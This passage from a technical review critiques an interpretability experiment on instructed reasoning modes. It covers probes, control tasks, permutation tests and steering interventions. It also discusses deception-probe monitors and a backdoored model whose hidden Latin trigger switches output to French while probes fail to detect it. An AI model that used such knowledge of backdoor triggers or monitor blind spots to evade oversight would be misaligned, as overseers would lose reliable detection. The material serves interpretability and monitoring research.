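The swap is more interesting than the post suggests when compared with the third run. In both, a Socratic system prompt led to texts that looked linear, to the author in the swap and to the judge in the third run. Yet the features classified the swapped texts as linear and most of the third run's Socratic texts as Socratic. The reason could be a difference in procedure, the user's instruction, or traces of the Socratic style that the judge missed.

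### Readers of the text

The claim that text-based classifiers fail depends on how well those classifiers are built. In the third run, word counts reached 68% overall when given the same classifier as the internal features, which scored about 70%. With the contrastive projection, word counts fell to 14%. Training accuracy was 86 points higher than test accuracy, so the projection had classified its training texts perfectly but learned nothing that worked on new topics.

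This is overfitting. Both tests presumably used the same words, and the random forest had already shown that those words often reveal the mode. A forest can concentrate on a few useful words, such as "however", whereas a neural projection has to set weights for every word in the vocabulary. It had roughly 80 training texts to do this with, if the experiment had about 100 in all. The 14% therefore shows that this projection did poorly with word counts, not that the signal is missing from the text.

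If each input were used with its better classifier, the internal features would score 78% and word counts 68%. With 100 texts, the 95% interval for this 10-point gap would be about −2 to 22 points, treating the two results as separate samples. The author had also tried more ways to improve the internal features than to improve the word counts.

Text embeddings scored 48% with the projection, well above the 20% expected from guessing. They came from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model designed to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Embeddings designed for that purpose are unlikely to preserve much style, so they are a weak test of whether style reveals the mode.

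The judge was also at a disadvantage because, unlike the random forest, it had no labelled examples. It had to guess what this model's Socratic texts look like when visible formatting is banned. The forest learned this from dozens of cases, and would have learned it equally well if the only clue had been a peculiar habit of wording.

The first run's result for confidence has a similar problem. The post reports 76.7% for "confident vs uncertain", which matches 23 correct out of 30. The wording suggests a choice between two modes, in which case guessing would have scored 50%. But the judge could also call these texts analytical, and usually did.

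A classifier can also score well on a single mode by naming that mode often. One that called every text Socratic would identify all the Socratic texts. The judge leaned towards "linear", and the post does not include how often the forest wrongly called other texts Socratic, so the gap between 65% and 28% may partly reflect how often each used the label "Socratic".

A fair comparison would give every method the same labelled texts, held-out topics and opportunity for tuning. The methods that read only the text should include at least a word-count forest, a classifier trained on sentence lengths, punctuation and connectives, a language model fine-tuned on the texts, and a judge given labelled examples. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a simple version of this check. Alongside its probes on hidden states, it trained a classifier on the frequencies of three- to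 five-character strings, which capture word endings and punctuation as well as vocabulary.

### A negative R² and a tie

The author used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, to predict each of the 366 internal features from the text. The usual measure of success is

R² = 1 − Σ(*z* − *ẑ*)² / Σ(*z* − *z̄*)²

where *z* is the true value, *ẑ* the prediction and *z̄* the average. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. The median R² was −1.11, which means that the squared errors were 2.11 times as large as they would have been for someone who always predicted the average. The score was negative for 363 features. The post calls them "anti-predicted" and treats this as confirmation of orthogonality.

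If the features had been unrelated to the text, a well-tuned regression would have predicted roughly the average and scored about 0. A score far below 0 shows that the regression fitted patterns in the training texts that did not hold for the others. This can happen whether or not a real relationship exists. For an ordinary regression with 80 training texts and normally distributed predictors, the expected R² on new texts is about −1.1 both with 41 predictors unrelated to the target and with 59 predictors that truly account for half of its variance. Ridge regression reduces this problem if its penalty is strong enough, but the penalty used here was evidently too weak.

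A footnote in the post gives more direct evidence. For every pair of texts, the author measured the distance between their internal features and the distance between their embeddings, and found a correlation of 0.40 between the two. The correlation would have been near 0 if the internal features shared nothing with the texts' meaning. The author accepts that topic explains more of the raw features than mode does, and says that the orthogonality appears only after the contrastive projection. But that projection is trained to bring texts in the same mode together whatever their topic, so a weaker effect of topic afterwards is expected and doesn't show whether the remaining signal comes from style.

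The author also added the embeddings to the internal features, which corrected the results for five texts and made the results for four others wrong. McNemar's test uses only these changes and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both directions were equally likely. Nine changes can't split more evenly than 5 to 4, so the *p*-value is 1.

Adding the embeddings to the internal features did not improve prediction of the mode, which fits redundancy at least as well as independence. The embeddings alone predicted the mode with 48% accuracy, so they held some information about it. If that information had been new, adding it should have helped. The lack of improvement suggests that the internal features already included it, although a small classifier may also have been unable to use the extra input.

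### How far 18 texts can go

The post mentions 18 Socratic texts when it describes the judge's mistakes, but gives no counts for the other readers. If they also had 18, the nearest counts to 65% and 45% are 12 and 8 correct. The *Wilson interval* gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For an observed proportion *p̂* in *n* texts, it is

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

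with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Reader of Socratic texts | Correct (inferred) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 12 of 18 | 44 to 84% |
| Word counts | 8 of 18 | 25 to 66% |
| Judge | 5 of 18 | 12 to 51% |

The internal features' accuracy is clearly above the 20% expected from guessing. Their interval overlaps heavily with that of the word counts, so the experiment gives little reason to think that they classify Socratic texts better than word counts do. A sample of 20 texts would match the reported percentages exactly, with 13 and 9 correct, and the two intervals would still overlap, at 43 to 82% and 26 to 66%.

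An experimenter who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 65% and 45%, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.20² ≈ 93

texts for each reader, if the readers saw different texts. Letting both readers classify the same texts can reduce the number. If exactly one of them were right on 30% of the texts, for example, about 57 would be enough.

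The gap between the internal features and the judge is larger. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.04 for 12 of 18 against 5 of 18. But the author singled out the Socratic mode because its gap was the widest of five. If no mode had a real difference, five independent comparisons would still have a 23% chance of producing at least one *p*-value below 0.05.

### Control tasks

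A probe may also succeed because it is powerful enough to learn almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a *control task*. For a probe that predicts parts of speech from hidden states, the control task gives each word the same random tag everywhere it appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

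Hewitt and Liang found that, for parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's summary of the work, warns that complex neural probes can memorise many labels regardless of the linguistic properties of the states. The warning applies to the LessWrong experiment, where only the neural projection produced clusters.

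Two papers criticise selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method in which the language model itself acts as the probe. The method scored 74% on the control task, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it look less selective than other probes, although the study's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the mistaken assumption that hidden states can't help predict random tags, when in fact they help by recording which word is present. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) says that control tasks target one specific failure, memorised links between words and labels, and argues that they do not suit its own probes for counting characters.

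The mode experiment also needs a different control task. If each text had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels on an unseen topic, so the control label has to follow an arbitrary rule that carries over to new texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this problem for hidden states taken from different positions in a model's written reasoning. One of its controls gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by detecting the position.

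For the LessWrong experiment, one could sort the texts into narrow bands by length and assign a random "mode" to each band. If the classifier learned these labels about as well as the real ones, its features would contain enough information about length to make length a serious rival explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the states encode the target property. That property could still be the style of the text.

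### Shuffled labels

A *permutation test* asks how often a result as good as the real one would arise if the labels meant nothing. In the mode experiment, the steps would be:

1. Shuffle the five mode labels within each topic, so that every topic still has one text per label.
2. Repeat the entire analysis, including any choice of features and the training of any projection.
3. Record the accuracy on unseen topics, and do this many times.

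If *b* of *B* shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the *p*-value is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). With 20 shuffles, the *p*-value therefore can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes about its own controls.

It is important to repeat the entire analysis each time the labels are shuffled. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which applies probes to models of brain recordings, reduced the dimensions and retrained the classifier for every shuffle, separately for each held-out group. On one dataset, the average score over 100 shuffles was 0.502, compared with 0.793 for the real labels.

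The LessWrong post reports no permutation test, though this would have been a more direct check for noise than looking for clusters. The third run would almost certainly have passed, because 70% on unseen topics is far above 20%. But passing would only show that the labels are related to something in the features, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to everything at once, including style, length and the stored instruction.

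*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from such a test. Its probes predict whether a model will answer a medical question correctly, and reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers fell to 0.488. The study concludes that its probes detect correctness rather than spurious structure. But if questions in some specialties were harder, a probe that detected only the specialty would also beat chance with the real labels and fall to chance with shuffled ones.

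Restricting the shuffles can rule out some rival explanations. *Learning to Read Out* swaps labels only among tokens that are similar in frequency, length and several other features. Similarly, shuffling mode labels only among texts of similar length would preserve any link between mode and length. If the real labels still did better than the shuffled ones, they would have to be related to something besides length.

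Another useful check would be to run the same texts through an untrained copy of Llama 3.2 3B, to show how much of the mode the features reveal through token identity, position and length alone. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) made a similar comparison when it tried to predict a small transformer's future answers from its hidden states before the model could give them correctly. The probe scored 5.6%, against 2.5% for an untrained copy and 2.5% expected from uniform guessing. However, some answers were more common than others, and allowing for this raised the baseline to 4.8%, so most of the apparent advantage disappeared. In the Llama experiment, the five modes seem to have been equally common, so 20% is the right baseline for guessing.

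### Choices made after seeing the results

The author found that attention and KV cache features worked best, dropped the others, and compared the remaining 366 features with the text. If the author chose the features using the same texts that were used to calculate the final score, the score is too high.

Four groups of features can be combined in 15 ways. Suppose every combination had a true accuracy of 65% and the experimenter measured each on 100 texts. The standard error would be 4.8 points, and the best of 15 independent measurements would average about 73%. Combinations tested on the same texts make similar mistakes, so the inflation from picking the best would be smaller, but not zero. In the medical study, probes with shuffled labels scored 0.488 averaged over all layers, but choosing the best layer for each model and style of question gave an average of about 0.56 and a maximum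 of 0.622.

To prevent this, the experimenter can choose the features separately for each group of held-out topics, using only the training topics, or fix the choice before generating new texts. The LessWrong post reports pre-registered predictions for specific experiments but does not describe either safeguard for the choice of features.

### Rotating the features

Another tempting control is to rotate the space of internal features at random and train the classifier again. The thought is that a real signal should survive a change of axes. For many classifiers, however, the outcome is certain in advance. A rotation replaces every vector *h* by *Qh*, where *QᵀQ* is the identity matrix. If a linear probe used weights *w* before, the weights *Qw* now give

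(*Qw*)ᵀ(*Qh*) = *w*ᵀ*QᵀQh* = *w*ᵀ*h*

so the probe can make exactly the same predictions. The length of the weight vector is unchanged too, so the penalty in ridge regression makes no difference. Rotations also preserve distances, and therefore nearest neighbours and silhouette scores. These methods would give the same results after rotation for a signal about processing, a signal about topic or pure noise.

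A random forest is sensitive to rotation because each split in its trees uses a single feature, such as whether the entropy exceeds 1.5 bits, and rotation blends the entropy with hundreds of other numbers. A drop in accuracy would show that the forest had relied on the original features individually, but not whether those features reflect content or processing.

Random projection to fewer dimensions is a related control. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses it and rightly describes it as a comparison with a compressed version of the states, not as a baseline for chance.

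### Length and the KV cache

The instruction to write flowing paragraphs does not make the texts equally long, and the post describes no control for length. Length matters most for the KV cache features, because some measures of change in the cache shrink automatically as the text grows.

*Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape*, which studied the same part of the model, shows how serious the problem can be. It gave Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B system prompts calling for a persona at five levels of intensity, then measured the geometry of the KV cache. After a linear correction for length, 9 of 16 comparisons were significant, even with a strict correction for multiple tests. When the study let the effect of length differ between the groups, every comparison fell to chance, with AUROC below 0.55.

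For example, suppose a measure equals 0.01 times the length in one mode and 0.02 times the length in the other, and each mode has texts of 100 and 300 tokens. The values are 1 and 3 in the first mode and 2 and 6 in the second. A single line fitted to all four values has a slope of 0.015. It leaves residuals of −0.5 and −1.5 in the first mode and 0.5 and 1.5 in the second, which separate the modes perfectly. Fitting a separate slope for each mode leaves no residuals. That may remove too much, because a difference in processing could be why the measure grows faster with length in the second mode.

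One effect in the persona study remained after the researchers also corrected an inconsistency in how they extracted the data. A measure of the shape of the cache's singular values rose with the intensity of the persona (rank correlation 0.67). But a persona changes the wording of the output, so this result raises the same question about style as the LessWrong post.

Edrington, Lyra and Watson make a broader claim in a paper on Zenodo, a repository without peer review. They report that the geometry of the cached keys differs between analytical, affective and other kinds of processing in 16 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and that states such as deception and refusal can be detected within a single model with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.995. They corrected for length with the linear method that proved insufficient in the persona study, so these figures must pass the stricter check before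 they can count as support.

The LessWrong post acknowledges the small samples and the single model, and describes a planned replication with more texts on an 8-billion-parameter model. No such replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The persona study included an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it used different prompts and features, so it is not a replication.

### What a replay of the texts would show

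The author could learn a lot without generating new texts by replaying the finished ones under one neutral prompt and training a new forest to recover the modes.

If the new forest still identified about 65% of the Socratic texts, the signal would have to be in the writing, even though the judge and the word counts had missed it. The post's claim would then be about usable information. That would be a worthwhile result, but it could hold even if the model had not used a different procedure.

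If accuracy fell to 20% instead, the next step would be to replay each text under both the Socratic and the linear instruction. Even if the classifier's predictions changed with the instruction, it might still be detecting a stored copy of that instruction.

The judge called 12 of the Socratic texts linear. The model may have ignored the instruction in some of them and planned through questions in others, as the author believes, but the reported accuracy counts "Socratic" as the right answer in both cases.

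## Testing whether the model uses the signal

Even if a probe passed every check so far and could identify which mode a model was in on unseen topics, the model might not use the signal the probe reads. A speedometer shows how fast a car is going, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the speed. A stored trace of the word "Socratic" would be a similar by-product if no later layer used it. To test whether the model uses the signal, researchers change it and observe what the model does.

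### Removing, adding and copying

Let *h* be the hidden state at some layer and token, and let *u* be a vector of length 1 along the direction that seems to carry the signal. The table shows three ways to change the reading *u* · *h*, with *u* = (0, 1) and *h* = (3, −2) as an example:

| Intervention | New state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing (ablation) | *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* | (3, 0) |
| Adding (steering) | *h* + α*u* | (3, 4) for α = 6 |
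| Copying (patching) from another run with state *s* | *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + (*u* · *s*)*u* | (3, 5) for *s* = (7, 5) |

The first coordinate, which might hold the topic, stays at 3 in every case.

Amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021) ablates a whole property. It erases the property with iterative nullspace projection and compares the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much erasing it changed the predictions. If a direction governs a mode, removing it should stop the model from following that mode, whatever the topic, while the text stays fluent and on topic. If the text becomes incoherent, the direction probably carried something more general.

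Conversely, adding the direction under a neutral prompt should produce the mode's behaviour on topics that weren't used to find the direction. But steering with a large α can push the state far outside its normal range, so it may show only that the direction can affect the model, not that it normally does.

Copying a value from a real run avoids extreme values along the direction. It also allows a strict test of whether the signal is separate from content. If an explanation of cycling receives the value from an explanation of why the sky is blue, the model should change how it explains cycling without starting to talk about the sky.

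All three tests need a behaviour that reveals the procedure the model is using. If a steered model only asks more questions, the direction may control just style. Test questions where the prompt contradicts the model's memory are more useful.

### A switch between context and memory

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models with prompts that each contained a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. Each pair of prompts differed only in the instruction. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered "Paris" when told to ignore the context and "London" when told to use it, so a model that always trusted the context would score zero.

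They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples and then looked for the layers that handle the instruction. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last token, between runs that differed only in the instruction, was enough to switch the answer. The answer from the context remained improbable until after layer 24, which suggests that the earlier layers carry the choice of source rather than the answer.

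Minder and colleagues then trained a single direction *u* after layer 16 so that copying the value along it from another run would make that run's answer as probable as possible. For the main test, they deleted the instruction from the prompt and set *u* · *h* to 6 to make the model answer from context, or to −6 to make it answer from memory. The model got 83% of pairs right, compared with 95% with written instructions. With the same direction, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not been fine-tuned on this task, got 73% right. In the base model, the direction failed completely without solved examples in the prompt but worked well with ten.

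The direction also transferred to other kinds of questions. In one arithmetic set, for example, the context says that 5 = 9 and the question asks for (5 + 1)/2, so the usual answer is 3 and the answer from the context is 5. Steering did about as well as written instructions, or better, on this set and on questions that required an extra inference. Models were generally better at following a context that stated the final answer than one that changed a single step. The direction may therefore control copying more than reasoning from a new premise. Minder and colleagues found corresponding directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B.

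This experiment held content fixed more strictly than any experiment on instructed modes. In the main test, the model receives the same prompt twice, and only one number in its hidden state differs. The pair score also avoids a weakness of the experiments on dark components, because the model has to produce the remembered answer, not just any plausible one. However, these answers are short, so the experiment provides little evidence about fluency or topic in longer texts.

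The direction may be just a stored copy of "ignore the context", but later layers act on it, so it would both record the instruction and control the procedure. Steering results also leave open whether the unedited model uses these directions to choose a source. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) tests this by estimating directions for a context's authority from prompts where context and memory agree, then exchanging the values between high- and low-authority prompts where the two conflict. Minder and colleagues have some indirect evidence on this question. Versions of the Llama model that separated the two instructions more widely along the direction also did better at the task (correlation 0.91).

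A later comparison, *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found weaker control when it applied Minder's method to four models and two datasets of conflicting facts. The method raised the share of answers from memory by 2.3 to 25.8 percentage points, and the share from the context by 2.8 to 9.4 points. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one dataset, 53.5% of answers came from memory when the model was steered towards memory, and 52.3% came from the context when it was steered towards the context. A pair is right only if both answers are, so the model got at most 52.3% of pairs right, well below the earlier 73%.

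Lou and colleagues obtained larger effects in most cases with a direction of their own, including a gain of 48.1 points towards memory in Gemma-2-9B. To compute it, they took the average hidden state for questions alone and subtracted the average for the same questions after a contradictory passage. The two sets of prompts differ in content, because only one includes passages. However, using supporting or irrelevant passages instead produced weaker effects, so the presence of extra text does not explain the whole result.

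### How copying can mislead

Copying along a direction can change a model's behaviour even when the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2023. In a two-coordinate example, the state is (1, 0) when the model follows the context and (−1, 0) when it follows memory. The first coordinate has no effect on later layers. Raising the second coordinate to 1 would make the model follow the context, but that coordinate is 0 in both runs, and the model chooses its source through a different mechanism.

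Copying either coordinate alone has no effect. The reading along the diagonal direction *u* = (1, 1)/√2 is 1/√2 in the context run and −1/√2 in the memory run, so copying it into the memory run adds √2 · *u* = (1, 1). The new state is (0, 1), and the model switches to the context. The copied value came from a real run, but the combined state never occurs naturally. A probe that reads *u* would also separate the two runs perfectly.

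A method that searches for the direction with the greatest effect on the answer, as Minder's does, might find a diagonal like this. One check is to copy the whole state, which in the example changes nothing and so exposes the illusion. In Llama, copying the complete attention outputs of five layers did switch the answer, so information about the choice does pass through them. This makes a pure illusion unlikely, but the learned direction could still mix the direction that actually carries the choice with a normally inactive one. A difference between averages is less vulnerable to this illusion. In the example it is (2, 0), which later layers ignore. It is therefore somewhat reassuring that Lou and colleagues could also steer models with such a difference.

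Non-linear maps create a more serious problem. Suppose researchers may use any invertible function to split a state into a "mode" and a remainder, change the mode, and convert the result back. Since different prompts almost always produce different states, a flexible enough function can act as a lookup table. For every question, it can swap the state under "ignore the context" with the state under "listen only to the context". The answer will then switch even if the model has no separate variable for the choice.

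Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. In their experiments, such maps achieved perfect scores on randomly initialised language models that could not do the task. A successful intervention is therefore informative only if the researchers limit the map beforehand. For example, they can use a single direction for all questions, which cannot store a separate answer for each one, and test it on new questions.

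### Reasoning against memorisation

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim about the procedures in this report's opening example. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question. They then took the average for questions that call for reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)\*3?", and subtracted the average for questions that call for memory, such as "What is the capital city of the USA?"

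To label the questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored each from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (multi-step reasoning). The rank correlation between this score and the reading along the direction was 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Hong and colleagues then steered four base models towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards memory on memory questions, choosing the strength on separate validation questions. The table shows the gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

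| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, memory questions | 7.2 | 12.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| PopQA (facts) | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C-Eval (humanities, in Chinese) | 2.2 | 0 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning questions | 9.3 | 15.5 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| MGSM (the same in several languages) | 6.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

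The median gain is 2.2 points. Hong and colleagues compare these results with those of the unsteered models, not with those from random vectors of the same length, tuned just as carefully. Some of the gain could therefore come from a change unrelated to reasoning, such as giving answers in the expected format more often.

The steering test held content fixed, because it compared each model's accuracy on the same questions with and without steering. But the two groups used to find the direction contained different questions. GPT-4o, which scored the questions, was instructed to add 0.5 if a question contained numerical values or percentages and another 0.3 if it required one calculation. Together, these were normally enough to put the question in the reasoning group. The direction may therefore represent something like "this is a mathematics problem". Adding that information could improve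 the answers without switching the model from recall to reasoning.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions of similar length in Qwen3-0.6B. One direction separated the groups with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 96%, so the wording alone was nearly enough to tell them apart. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, a new direction separated the groups almost as well, but its average cosine with the old one was only 0.45. The study made no interventions, so it can't show whether either direction affected the answers.

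Hong and colleagues' best evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 problem templates from GSM8K and changes details such as the numbers. Steering towards reasoning improved accuracy on both the original and the altered problems. Steering away from it reduced accuracy more on the altered problems, and a very small step away slightly improved accuracy on the originals. This pattern would be expected if the models had memorised some of the original answers, but also if the altered problems were harder and so more sensitive to any disturbance.

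In another test, they selected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and where its internal reading disagreed with GPT-4o's label. Steering towards the label raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. However, accuracy could only rise from zero. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so replacing each wrong answer with a random one of the other nine would raise accuracy to 11%.

One example does look like a change of procedure. The question gives the speed *v* of a sound wave and asks how fast a wave with four times the frequency would travel. The unsteered model worked through a faulty calculation and answered *v*/4. When steered towards memory, it stated that the speed of sound does not depend on frequency and answered *v*. But this is a selected case, and it shows only that the written explanation changed.

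A stricter experiment would use questions where recall and calculation give different answers, for instance in the models that had memorised tags for certain sums. If Hong's direction controls whether a model recalls or calculates, moving one of these models towards memory should make it give a sum's tag, and moving it towards reasoning should make it give the same sum's total.

### Counting the characters in a line

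In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a signal that is not about meaning, the number of characters in the current line, from its geometry to its effect on the output. To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line, they replaced the line breaks in varied prose with new ones that gave each text a fixed maximum width, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well. To do this, it must keep track of the line's length, although its tokens do not come with character counts.

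After the second layer, the average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A curve has advantages over a straight line because it can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without making the vectors for large counts enormous, and because a linear transformation can rotate it. Certain attention heads use such a rotation to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. The rotation aligns each count with a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together give a finer estimate of the space left.

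In one prompt with a line width of 50, the current line has 42 characters and the next word needs 10, so the word does not fit in the 8 left. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a single flat boundary in the combined space can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, such a boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.91.

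Gurnee and colleagues then removed the six-dimensional subspace from one early layer. This greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. They also replaced the average state for 42 characters with the average for other counts, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly, even when they changed only the six dimensions. The intervention meets the standard set for the mode experiments because it affected one specific behaviour across varied prose and left the prediction of ordinary words largely intact. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a subspace may carry other features too, but consider this less likely here because the character count is active at nearly every token.

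The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to predict an error. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which separates sections in listings of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, these heads attended to both it and the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next line break correctly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

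The character count is nearly independent of a text's topic, and the model uses it. But the count reflects the text's form, since anyone with the text can count the characters. It is an intermediate value in a procedure, like the carry in a sum, and an observer can't infer from it which of several procedures the model is following.

### A signal that the probes missed

A model can also use a signal that probes fail to find. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a hidden trigger during training, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 32 layers on 30 pairs of English and French sentences. The probes identified ordinary French in every layer, but in layers 17 to 26 they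 classified prompts with the trigger as English with high confidence.

The trigger's effect nevertheless passed through those layers. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the last token with one from a run in which the trigger had been corrupted. When the corruption used random English words in place of the trigger, the replacement cancelled about 95% of the shift towards French. With random noise it cancelled more than 100%, but this figure is inflated because noise often made the model produce gibberish. Most of the conversion of the signal into a preference for French words happened in the feed-forward part of the final layer.

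The paper describes the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French, but cautions that the differences between the French and English versions of a sentence pointed in consistent directions only in layers 0 to 5. The middle and late layers, where the probes missed the signal, had no stable French direction for it to be orthogonal to. The paper therefore relies mainly on the interventions.

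Those interventions can't establish orthogonality either, because they replaced the entire state at the last token. The model predicts the next token from that state, so replacing it after the final layer would remove the trigger's effect no matter how the model had encoded it. The interventions show that the effect passes through this position, but not which part of the state carries it.

The probes may have failed because they were trained on French and English sentences, and the middle layers might represent the presence of the trigger without yet representing French. A probe trained on prompts with intact and scrambled triggers might detect the trigger easily. A search for modes can fail in the same way if a probe is trained on one form of the signal and the model uses another.

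## What internal readings add to reading the text

An internal reading is useful only if an observer can learn something from it that a good reader of the text would miss. A signal can affect a model's behaviour and still be of little use in this sense. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a character count to break lines, but an observer can get the same count from the text.

### The same monitor with and without the reading

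A direct test starts with a monitor, meaning any system that watches a model for some property, such as deception. The experimenter measures how well the monitor does from the text alone, then gives the same monitor the internal reading as well:

gain = *A*(text and reading) − *A*(text)

where *A* is the monitor's accuracy. Parrack and colleagues (2025) call this gain the *black-to-white boost*, as Denamganaï recounts in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). It is a practical counterpart of the usable information that conditional probing estimates. Both scores should come from new topics and new tasks.

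Parrack and colleagues gave a monitor scores from deception probes. The scores improved the monitor's performance only slightly, and made it worse on the one dataset where the text alone showed whether the model was telling the truth. A monitor can do worse with extra information if it gives a poor probe more weight than the evidence in the text.

How much an internal reading adds depends heavily on the text reader it is compared with. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained a probe to predict where a model would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics, and tested it on 135 families of problems. The probe's AUROC was about 0.76, compared with 0.599 for a classifier that read the model's written reasoning and 0.480 for a language model used as judge. But a classifier fitted to the entropy of the model's predictions reached 0.727, and the 95% interval for the probe's lead over it ran from −0.074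 to 0.141, so the probe may be no better than that classifier.

In the same study, adding hidden states to a model that combined the other measures raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, with an interval for the gain of −0.001 to 0.137. Without hidden states, the combined model scored lower than entropy alone, so it was not the best available baseline. Entropy is also an internal reading, because it is computed from the logits, but it is much easier to obtain than hidden states.

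Question difficulty can account for much of a probe's apparent success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a hidden-state probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The strongest baseline used the question's category, which largely determined its difficulty. The probe did 2.4 percentage points better than this baseline overall and 2.5 points worse on obscure questions, both within the noise.

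For a fair comparison, the text reader also needs all the relevant text. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes predicted a model's decision whether to intervene only modestly better than a word-count classifier before the model had reasoned, and substantially better afterwards. But the classifier read only the prompt, so the larger gap after reasoning may reflect what the model wrote in its reasoning.

Adding a probe can help stronger text readers too. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared its probes with prompted and fine-tuned language models and found that many combinations of a probe and a language model did better than either alone. The combination with a prompted Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, did much worse than the probe alone. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on its content, so the gains from combining suggest that the language models had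 missed some of that content, not that the probes had detected how a model was processing it.

### Detecting errors from a computational graph

A more detailed internal reading might reveal how a model makes a mistake. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to detect wrong steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They replaced each feed-forward layer with a *transcoder*, a network that imitates the layer using at most 128 of its own 131,072 features for each token. These features are easier to interpret than the original neurons.

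At the end of each step, the researchers traced influence backwards from the logits to build an *attribution graph*, which links the input tokens, active features and possible next tokens. They summarised each graph with measures such as the number of active features, the strength of their activations and the density of the connections. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from these measures.

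The classifier did well on the task it was trained on, but poorly on the others. The table gives its AUROC on Boolean logic, arithmetic and GSM8K's school mathematics problems:

| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Boolean only | same task | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic only | 0.62 | same task | 0.57 |
| GSM8K only | 0.46 | 0.55 | same task |
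| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Strongest baseline | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

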